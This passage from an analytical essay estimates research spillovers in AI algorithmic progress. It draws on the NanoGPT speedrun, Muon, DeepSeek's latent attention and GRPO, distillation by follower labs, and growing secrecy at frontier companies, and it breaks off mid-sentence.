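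Others also deserve part of the credit. Khona and colleagues show that Muon makes the same adjustment as an older optimiser, Shampoo, with its running averages switched off, so someone else might well have found it. Using Muon at scale also took a lot of engineering. Developers usually spread an optimiser's work over many chips by cutting the matrices into pieces, but Muon needs them whole, so Nvidia had to design a different way to divide the work.

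### What the speedrun cost

The speedrun offers a rare chance to compare outside effort with the gains it produced. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips of a specified type. They can change almost anything about the method, and every record comes with its code.

Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that this took about 1,650 hours of work, less than a year for one full-time researcher. From the 19th record on, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours.

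METR based these figures on interviews with two leading contributors and on a language model's rough estimates from the code. The contributors recalled about 140 hours of work on six records that together gained 9.8%. The model's estimates were too low, so METR raised them by 58%. For one record, the original estimate was about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered 40.

The true total is certainly higher. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and METR can count that time only for people who eventually set a record. The total also leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas.

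It also leaves out the research that the contestants borrowed. Before the 19th record, a 1% improvement took little more than an hour, because contestants were mostly applying techniques that others had published. In a separate note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Imported ideas gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3-fold and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold. In log units, the invented ideas account for about 14% of the gain, and Muon alone accounts for half of that. Outsiders could therefore pass on only part of the 33-fold speed-up to frontier companies, because a good part of it came from those companies.

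Even with this much data, r depends on whom one counts. From the 19th record to April 2026, training time fell by 57%, which makes efficiency 2.3 times as high. Total hours rose about fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,650. Using accumulated effort, as Eth and Davidson do:

r = ln 2.3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.5

Suppose the contestants also drew on 10,000 hours of earlier research by other people, an invented figure. The total then rises only from 10,330 to 11,650 hours, and r is about 7. METR instead reasons that, since a 1% gain took about the same number of hours throughout, ideas weren't getting harder to find and β was close to 0, which would make r very large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

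A count of people may also soon miss some of the effort, because AI agents have begun to contribute. Four of the first 77 records credit an agent alongside a person. METR had agents try to improve on the 78th record, giving each up to $10,000 for computing and model use, and the best two found improvements of about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimates that people would have achieved the same for less than $4,000, so a count that left out agents still missed little in mid-2026.

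### Do small-scale gains survive at large scale?

A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and outsiders mostly test on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper led by Gundlach, gives some reason for concern. At the smallest training budgets, the tested methods give a combined 7.9-fold gain, which rises only to 76-fold after adding rough estimates for better data and other untested methods. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

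*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the difference to gains that grow with compute. A model's avoidable error usually falls as a power of the compute, C, used to train it:

error with the old method = a · C^(−p)

error with the new method = b · C^(−q)

Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed:

gain = k · C^(1 − p/q)

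Here k is a constant that depends on a, b and q. The gain is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and grows with compute if q is larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in this way, rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in the experiments as the accuracy target became stricter.

Outsiders therefore benefit less from such methods. They are also less likely to discover them, since a university team that tries one on a small model sees a small gain and may drop it. The paper raises the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A team without much compute would have no reason to pursue those.

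In the same experiments, however, Adam's advantage over an older optimiser barely changed with scale, nor did the combined gain from a set of later improvements to the Transformer. Most outsiders' work resembles these improvements more than the invention of the Transformer, so it has a reasonable chance of carrying over to larger models.

Sanderson and colleagues similarly divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit only at high compute. To test the division, they trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps and measured how many fewer steps each method needed to match the standard model. A value above 1 means the method needed fewer steps.

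| Method | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between attention heads | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
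| Sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues think this confirms their framework. The two compute-dependent methods did improve with size, as predicted. But the gain from the three supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half in log units when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept falling at that rate, these methods would help a large model very little.

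The experiment is too small to settle the question. The models trained for about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, and some of the results are inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower error than the standard model. Under the definition used, that should give both of them values of at least 1.

The speedrun covers a wider range of sizes. Gundlach reports that its methods save almost as much in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as in a 124-million-parameter one. Jordan himself expects that some of the tricks won't work at other sizes. For example, a learning rate tuned for one model size may be useless at another.

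METR says Muon's benefits grow with scale, while Gundlach sees no strong dependence on scale in any of the speedrun's methods. Nvidia's results with large batches favour METR's view. Either way, developers have now used Muon successfully in models over 10,000 times the size of the one Jordan designed it for, which is better evidence than any extrapolation from small experiments.

### Academic compute

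There are few direct figures on how much compute academics have, but we can estimate how far a fixed budget has fallen behind. On Gundlach's figures, a dollar bought about 11 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2019, or 1.6 times as much each year. Barnett found that the compute needed for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a university group whose budget stayed the same would have been able to buy about a ninth as large a share of the compute needed for a typical innovation in 2024 as in 2019. To keep up, it would have had to increase its spending by more than half every year.

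Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, write that they couldn't afford large experiments even for their study of scale.

Academics also produce a shrinking share of new open models. Blankvoort (2025), in *The role of Big Tech in open-source AI*, counted the models in the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of openly released systems. Academic institutions had produced nearly a third of them, but a much smaller share of the latest ones. These shares are better evidence of who can pay to train a model than of who has useful ideas.

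Ideas can still be cheap to test. The two speedrun contributors METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. They ran most of their experiments on a single chip, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. At 2024 prices, a record run of under two minutes costs about a dollar.

This works because the speedrun's goal is a small model. Testing whether an idea helps a frontier model can cost millions of dollars, so academics can still propose methods but increasingly depend on companies to test them at scale, as happened with Muon. If that continues, the spillover weight for academics will depend partly on how many outside ideas companies choose to test.

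### A few people do most of the work

Most papers never affect the training of a leading model, so counting their authors overstates outside input. For example, Khona and colleagues list ten published variants of the optimiser Muon. Counting papers gives these variants together ten times the weight of the original, but they don't include the refinement that three large developers found useful.

The speedrun is just as uneven. The top 10 of its 38 contributors produced 90% of the speed-up, about 25 times as much per person as the other 28. Counting records instead of people doesn't solve the problem, because the two contributors METR interviewed set 30% of the records but produced only 12% of the speed-up. These figures include only people who set at least one record, so the gap between the best contributors and everyone who tried must be wider.

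A constant spillover weight works even if outsiders contribute unevenly, as long as the productive minority grows as fast as the whole group. If 500 out of 10,000 outsiders do all the useful work, an average weight per head gives the right total. But if the group doubles to 20,000 while the productive core stays at 500, the right weight falls by half. An analyst who keeps the old weight will overstate the growth in outsiders' contribution and underestimate r.

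### Counting only influential work

One remedy is to count only the outside research that large developers adopted. That would exclude the thousands of papers that had no effect on frontier models and shrink the outside group to perhaps a few hundred people, each weighted far more heavily than an average author.

Counting only influential research is a problem because we learn which research was influential only afterwards. Suppose that 1,000 outsiders work on new methods in one year and companies adopt ten of those methods. Five years later, 4,000 outsiders do this work, but good ideas have become harder to find and companies again adopt ten. Outside research has grown by 0.28 a year in log units, while the count of influential work hasn't grown at all. If outsiders did all the research and efficiency grew by 1.1 a year in log units, the true r would be about 4, but an estimate based on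 influential papers would be infinite. The count leaves out failures, and their rising number is the sign that ideas are getting harder to find.

Timing also distorts the series. A list of influential methods compiled at the end of 2024 would have left out Muon, because no large developer had yet documented using it. The most recent years are therefore always undercounted, which lowers measured growth and raises r. Early years are undercounted too, because inventories of current models omit methods that developers once used and later replaced. This has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

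Hindsight also inflates the spillover weight itself. Suppose Muon saved frontier companies as much as it saved the speedrun, a gain of 0.23. Spread over all 1,650 hours of speedrun work, that gain is about 0.28 per person-year. If 5,000 researchers inside frontier companies produce a yearly gain of 1.1, each contributes 0.00022, so the weight for a speedrun contributor would be over 1,000. That figure isn't credible, because the speedrun gets attention partly for having produced Muon, and the calculation leaves out every similar project that produced nothing.

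A safer method is to choose the group using only what was known at the time, so that later events can't change who is in it. For each year, an analyst could take the outsiders whose methods large developers had adopted in the previous three years and count all their research, including the failures. This would miss newcomers, and it might have missed the people behind Muon in 2024.

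## Do Chinese laboratories and other companies behind the leaders count?

Researchers at companies behind the frontier contribute to frontier progress when the leading companies adopt their methods. If OpenAI copies a method from DeepSeek, for example, DeepSeek's researchers have helped to move the frontier and belong in the research input. Copying in the other direction improves DeepSeek's models without moving the frontier. Chinese laboratories have produced several methods that other developers copied, but it is harder to establish whether the leaders were among those developers.

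### Latent attention

When a language model generates text, it compares each new fragment with the earlier ones. For every earlier fragment it stores a key, which helps determine whether the fragment is relevant, and a value, which holds the content. This key-value cache grows with the text, and fetching it from memory soon takes longer than the calculations.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention makes the cache smaller. The model compresses the keys and values for all its attention heads into one short list of numbers, c:

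c = D · h

keys = K · c

values = V · c

Here h is the model's internal description of a fragment, and D, K and V are matrices it learns during training. The model stores only c and a small extra key that records the fragment's position. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this method performs about as well as standard attention.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that DeepSeek-V3's cache uses 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. Part of this difference arises because Llama has about twice as many layers. Latent attention itself makes the cache roughly 3.6 times smaller.

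Like FlashAttention, this method hardly changes the number of calculations in training, so it adds little to most estimates of g_A. But it makes models cheaper to run, which is what matters for a workforce of automated researchers. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts reduces training compute much more. Zhao and colleagues report that training with it takes about 250 billion calculations per token, a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. Google had made the technique practical years before, however, so DeepSeek deserves credit only for refining it.

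Other Chinese developers have adopted DeepSeek's attention methods. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of 11 of the strongest open-weight models in September 2026. Two of the models are DeepSeek's own, and three more use its methods: Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Zhipu's GLM models also use DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a scoring step that takes little compute first selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. *LongStraw* (2026) describes the settings of GLM-5.2, which allow at most 2,048 of these tokens. To reduce compute further, Zhipu added its own change, running the selection step in only 21 of the model's 78 layers and reusing a nearby layer's selection in the other 57.

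Copying DeepSeek's latent attention took some work. In tests for *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu found that it did worse than grouped-query attention, Google's older way of saving memory, until the company changed how the Muon optimiser handled the matrices involved. Zhipu also cut the number of attention heads by a third, because DeepSeek had chosen that number to suit one particular chip. A frontier company with different chips would probably have to make similar changes.

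Moonshot has produced a method that others have copied too. Three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. For each new fragment, the model looks up what its memory already holds under the fragment's key and corrects the difference:

new memory = faded memory + β · (new value − recalled value) · keyᵀ

β sets the size of the correction. In an earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, the whole memory fades at one rate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Moonshot's version gives each part of the memory its own rate, so a model can keep some information while it forgets the rest. Zhipu uses the method in GLM-5.3-Flash, alongside DeepSeek's sparse attention. The developers of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tried it in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Maths scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage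 points over Gated DeltaNet, and they adopted it.

Alibaba's latest Qwen models still use Gated DeltaNet. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, see no sign that developers are converging on one design, and DeepSeek itself has moved on from plain latent attention. So some of these methods may save compute for only a year or two before developers replace them.

### Group relative policy optimisation

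DeepSeek's other widely copied method is for reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training. The model attempts a maths problem and receives a reward, and the training program has to determine whether the reward was better than expected. OpenAI's older method, PPO, does this by training a second model to predict the reward. That model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power.

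In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers got rid of the second model. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question many times, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question.

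The best-documented use of this work at a large American company comes from Meta. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from a method close to GRPO and used over 400,000 chip-hours to test changes to it. They took two improvements from MiniMax, another Chinese company. The first was to calculate the model's final layer with more precise numbers, which raised the estimated ceiling on a set of maths problems from 52% to 61%. The second was CISPO, which changes how the model learns from its answers. When the probability of a fragment of an answer has shifted too far, CISPO limits the fragment's influence instead of ignoring it, as PPO and GRPO do. They also tested GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen group, which did almost as well as CISPO.

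MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that its reinforcement learning method, CISPO, matched a popular variant of GRPO with half the training steps. The overall saving depends on reinforcement learning's share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so halving the reinforcement learning compute would have saved under 2% of the total. If reinforcement learning takes up half of all training compute, the same method would save a quarter of the total. An estimate of g_A that covers only pre-training excludes these savings.

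Meta's study shows that ideas from Chinese laboratories reach well-funded American researchers, but not that those ideas reach the frontier. Meta trailed the leaders at the time, and the study describes a research recipe rather than a product.

### Did the leaders need these methods?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their models or training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Outsiders have to rely partly on what executives say. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had advances that Meta hoped to "implement in our systems", according to Fortune (2025).

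Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less impressed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he credited DeepSeek with innovations in the key-value cache and in mixture of experts, and expected American companies to adopt any they hadn't already found. But he thought DeepSeek-V3's training cost was on trend. He reasoned that if costs fall fourfold a year and V3 is a factor of two behind year-old American models on the scaling curve, it should cost about an eighth as much to train as they did. He expected American companies to match that cost soon through their own progress rather than by copying DeepSeek.

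Amodei was defending his company's lead and arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down a Chinese rival. But his argument is still relevant, because DeepSeek's credit depends on what the leaders gain from its methods. As with Muon, a leader that already had an equally good method gains nothing, while one that would have found DeepSeek's method six months later gains six months' use of it. DeepSeek deserves full credit only if the leader would never have found the method.

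In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) describes a smaller benefit. Chinese laboratories publish very thorough reports, which save their peers from testing the same ideas. This could save a lot of compute. Lambert cites estimates by Epoch AI and by Ai2, the developer of the open Olmo models, that research uses about 80% of the compute behind a leading model and the final training run about 20%. Closed companies can read the reports too, but Lambert thinks they often gain less because they are some months ahead.

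### What followers take from leaders

The flow in the other direction is probably larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with little compute can make up for it by using it more efficiently. The gap is wide: in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to close it:

- Invent better methods faster than the leaders. Only this could take a follower past the frontier. A shortage of compute may encourage bolder ideas, but leaders can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.
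- Copy the leaders' methods, by hiring their staff or by working backwards from what they publish. This can happen within months, but leaders can copy followers just as easily, particularly when the followers publish.
- Distil the leaders' models by training on their outputs. (Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next fragment, which outsiders seldom see.)

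Epoch AI thinks the third helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, perhaps 100 billion tokens in total. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into smaller ones.

The measured reduction in compute from distillation varies widely by task. Smaller Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and orders of magnitude less on a set of maths problems. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that the reduction is several-fold, short of the tenfold needed. Part of the evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one part of its training.

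Distillation also works less well for smaller student models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and the leaders can refuse to sell access to their best models.

Distillation complicates estimates of r because a student model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a leader trains a model with 100 units of compute. A follower could match it with 60 units using its own methods, or with 20 if it also trains on the leader's outputs. The apparent efficiency gain is ln(100/20), or 1.6 in log units, but only ln(100/60), or 0.5, comes from the follower's methods. An analyst who credits the follower's researchers with the full 1.6 overstates their contribution by more than a factor of three.

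Companies that copy the leaders still need to do research. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Companies behind the leaders may employ many capable researchers who mostly work on finding out what the leaders already know.

### What the lag shows

Open models, many of them Chinese, now catch up in about five or six months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared them with the closed models that began each recent stage of AI development. Their figures for the last two stages are:

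| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | DeepSeek's R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

These lags measure the time taken to match a particular model, but the leaders released newer ones in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so there had probably been two or three more by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work. Release dates also make the lags somewhat imprecise, because companies hold models back for testing. GPT-4, for example, was finished 218 days before its release.

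Epoch AI finds a fairly constant gap on its own capabilities index. Zhipu's chief executive has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Even a very short lag wouldn't show that followers push the frontier. Suppose followers invent nothing and copy everything after L months:

follower's capability now = leader's capability L months ago

If the lag L stays at five months, followers improve as fast as leaders do, and they can do so without adding anything to the leaders' progress. If L falls from eight months to five over a year, followers cover 15 months of frontier progress in 12. Better methods of their own could explain that, but so could faster copying, more distillation or more chips. The lag mostly measures how quickly ideas spread from leaders to followers. To find out whether followers also contribute to leaders' progress, one would need to look for cases where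 leaders adopt followers' methods, or where followers set records that leaders then have to match.

A short lag makes followers' research more likely to be useful to the leaders. A laboratory five months behind works on nearly the same problems at nearly the same scale, so the leaders have less reason to doubt its results than those of a university group, which can usually test only small models.

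### Chip makers, other technology firms and data suppliers

Chip makers do several kinds of work, and only some of it is included in the measured gains. Nvidia's software for large training runs saves time without reducing the number of calculations, as do similar techniques on Barnett's list. If the software increases a run's speed by 50%, an estimate of g_A based on cost or time includes a gain of ln 1.5, or 0.41, while one based on training compute includes no gain.

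Better hardware doesn't belong in g_A. Zhao and colleagues calculate that faster links between chips could raise DeepSeek-V3's maximum output speed from 67 tokens a second to about 1,200, with no change to the model. The people who design those links shouldn't be counted as AI researchers in the research input. If the analyst includes experiment compute in E, their work is already counted as extra compute, and adding them as staff would count it twice. Nvidia's researchers who compare optimisers should count, because a better optimiser reduces the calculations needed. It makes sense to divide researchers by the kind of work they do, even within the same company.

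Like the Chinese laboratories, large technology firms without a leading model contribute to frontier progress when a leader uses their research. Meta's reinforcement learning study is a plausible example. It found that some methods that look better in small experiments do worse in large ones, and that the early part of a stable run predicts the rest fairly well. A frontier company could use both findings to avoid expensive mistakes.

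These firms also complicate the narrow definition because they can join or leave the frontier. If the frontier companies have 10,000 researchers and a firm with 3,000 produces a record-setting model, the count rises by 30%, or 0.26 in log units, even though no one has started new research. The analyst can avoid this by measuring growth only among companies that were in the group in both years.

Suppliers of training data and practice environments have a stronger claim than either. A practice environment is a set of automatically scored tasks, such as repairing faulty programs, that a model can learn from by trial and error. Better data count as algorithmic progress, and their effect can be large. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks, and attributes this to careful data selection and cleaning.

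If a frontier company buys such data, the gain appears in g_A, but the people who made the data aren't in the company's headcount. Because the company paid for the data, the gain isn't a spillover, and the supplier's work should count like the company's own research, in proportion to what the company buys. Spending is a better guide to this contribution than staff numbers. Leaving it out would bias r upward if spending on data grows faster than research staff. Suppose suppliers provide a tenth of research input and grow at 1.5 a year in log units, while company staff grow at 0.85. Including suppliers raises g_E to 0.92 and lowers r from 1.3 to 1.2.

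Some of this work raises benchmark scores more than ability, since a supplier can build environments that closely resemble the tests. The supplier's staff still helped produce the measured gain, so dropping them from E would leave E and g_A mismatched. It would be better to correct g_A for the inflated scores.

### Three rules for followers

The simplest rule is to exclude followers. This fits Amodei's view that the leaders would have made the same progress without them, and it avoids counting people who mainly reconstruct other companies' results. But excluding them means assuming that every method from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax came too late to help any leader, which seems unlikely given the many documented adoptions elsewhere.

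Including followers fully is reasonable when the output is catch-up progress, but for the frontier it gives a researcher at Zhipu the same weight as one at OpenAI. The difference in compute alone makes this doubtful. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on compute, a laboratory with the same staff as a leader and a tenth of the compute has 0.1^0.67, or about 21%, of the leader's research input. The discount would be smaller for a better-equipped follower. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies, which would give it about 50% to 60% of a leader's research input with equal staff.

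Followers often rediscover what leaders already know, but this is a weaker reason to discount their work than it might seem. Leaders such as Anthropic also rediscover each other's secrets, and nobody excludes them for it.

The third rule counts only what followers publish. Publication is how most of their ideas could reach a leader, though the rule misses what researchers take with them when they change jobs. The rule should also cover released models, since outsiders can learn a good deal from a model's settings, as they did with GLM-5.2. As with academics, the analyst should count all the research at laboratories that publish, including research that failed.

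Publication policies change, however. Baidu began to release its models openly after DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba keeps its best ones closed. Under this rule, a laboratory that stops publishing drops out of E even if its staff keeps growing. Excluding it is correct for measuring spillovers, but can make the measured growth of E erratic.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that leaders and followers each have 5,000 researchers. As before, leaders' staff grow at 0.85 a year and efficiency at 1.1. The third rule uses a spillover weight of about 0.1, which assumes that followers have 21% of the leaders' research input per head and that half of their results reach a leader in time to be useful. The followers' growth rates are invented.

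| Rule | r if followers grow at 0.5 | r if followers grow at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude followers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Include only what they publish | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Include them fully | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Researchers at followers affect r much less than academics do at the same weight, because there are far fewer of them. The third rule gives nearly the same r as excluding them, so an analyst who is unsure of the exact weight can guess with little effect on the result. Full inclusion changes r more, but it is justified only if a researcher at a follower adds as much to the frontier as one at a leader, and the evidence on compute and copying suggests otherwise.

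## How has secrecy since 2020 changed the flow of ideas?

Frontier companies disclose much less about how they build their models than they did in 2020, but they can still read whatever others publish. So secrecy has probably reduced the flow of ideas out of these companies, and between them, more than the flow into them. This is a reason to gradually lower the outsiders' spillover weight in estimates of frontier progress, but not to drop outsiders from the count.

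### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for a well-funded rival to attempt a copy. Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted nearly all of the equivalent details about GPT-4.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters in 96 layers | Withheld |
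| Design | GPT-2's, with a sparser form of attention in some layers | A Transformer |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each of five sources | Public and licensed data |
| Training settings | Batch sizes and learning rates for eight models | Withheld |
| Compute | Total for each model | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |

In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues explained how they had filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, and admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of the model and its training, citing competition and safety. It did publish a graph of how well smaller models predicted GPT-4's error, but the graph shows their compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

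Google became more secretive at about the same time. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* cites a Washington Post report that in early 2023 Google stopped letting its researchers publish AI work until the company had a chance to use it in products. In the same article, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls his company's earlier openness "wrong".

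Google DeepMind, which according to Sifted produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, followed in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today.

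An embargo has less effect on growth than one might think. Suppose DeepMind publishes everything after exactly six months. Outsiders then see the results of the research input it had half a year earlier. With DeepMind's staff growing at 0.34 a year in log units, that input is smaller by:

1 − exp(−0.34 × 0.5) ≈ 16%

The flow of ideas drops once, by 16%, and then grows as fast as before. Secrecy would reduce the flow further each year only if the embargo kept lengthening or DeepMind permanently withheld a growing share of its papers.

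### Transparency scores and paper counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

The scores are not directly comparable from year to year because the method changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which caused much of the improvement. In 2025 they rewrote the questions and added new companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Still, among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI went from the most transparent in 2023 to the least transparent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

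The index is also a poor guide to the spillover weight. Only about four of the 100 questions concern model design or training methods. Others cover matters such as water use and whistleblower protection. IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. But other developers have adopted several of DeepSeek's methods, and nothing in the index suggests that IBM has had a similar influence.

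The scores on training data are more useful, because better data may account for much of the progress in efficiency. Companies were already secretive about data in 2023, when *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave them an average score of 20% on data and 48% on methods. In 2025, data and compute were still among the subjects they disclosed least about.

Counts of papers show a much smaller change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that at five AI conferences, the share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. It suggests that companies may simply have moved to cheaper and faster ways of publishing.

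The number of company preprints, papers posted online without waiting for a journal or conference, has risen. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), papers written entirely by company researchers rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, and papers written jointly with academics rose from 2,528 to 7,441. Of the papers with known affiliations, 38% included company researchers in 2021 and 35% did in 2025. Affiliations are missing for about a third of the papers, so the small decline may not be real.

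Companies are evidently selective about what they keep secret. A company can publish hundreds of papers a year and still withhold the few that would most help a rival. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that Google and Microsoft have published more papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) than any other institution.

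Publication may also have fallen relative to the number of researchers. Company preprints, including joint ones, grew at about 0.28 a year, while the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grew at about 0.57. If these three companies' papers grew at the industry-wide rate, their papers per employee fell by about 0.29 a year. This is a rough guess, because many of the new staff work in sales and other jobs that produce no papers.

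### Who is open in 2026?

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists training code and training time among the details that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose for their largest systems. This secrecy has already distorted the public data on model size. The largest reported models have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, but the frontier companies stopped reporting their models' sizes, so nobody can tell from these figures whether models stopped growing. Estimates of training compute, which don't depend on disclosure, kept rising.

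The companies have also begun to restrict access to the models themselves. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Google first offered its Gemini 4 Argon model only to selected cybersecurity workers, and that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few organisations. Safety was one reason, but restricted access also makes it harder for rivals to study or distil a model. OpenAI says it shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it attributes partly to people linked to Moonshot.

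Companies still share some information with governments and auditors. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on private disclosure. This may help with safety, but it adds nothing to w unless other developers can use the information.

There has been at least one step toward openness. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on its progress in pre-training, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). A company can publish such figures without revealing its methods, so they could improve estimates of g_A without changing the flow of ideas.

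Chinese laboratories remain much more open about their methods, as the technical reports for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 show. Chinese research is also becoming more prominent. Stanford HAI counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But openness can be temporary. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving further towards closed releases, and isn't sure whether Baidu has returned to closed releases too. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, yet by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

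### One-sided secrecy

A frontier company that stops publishing can still read other people's papers. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design, but its report on the model credits Google's Transformer and uses academic benchmarks. Epoch AI observes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. Methods such as Muon and DeepSeek's latent attention were available to all of them the day they were published.

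Outsiders' work can nevertheless become less useful to the companies. Researchers who don't know what the companies have already solved will spend more of their time solving it again. Suppose outsiders produce 100 usable ideas a year. At first the companies already have 20 of them, so 80 are useful. Five years later, the companies already have 70, so only 30 are useful, even if their staff read every paper. In that case the spillover weight falls at:

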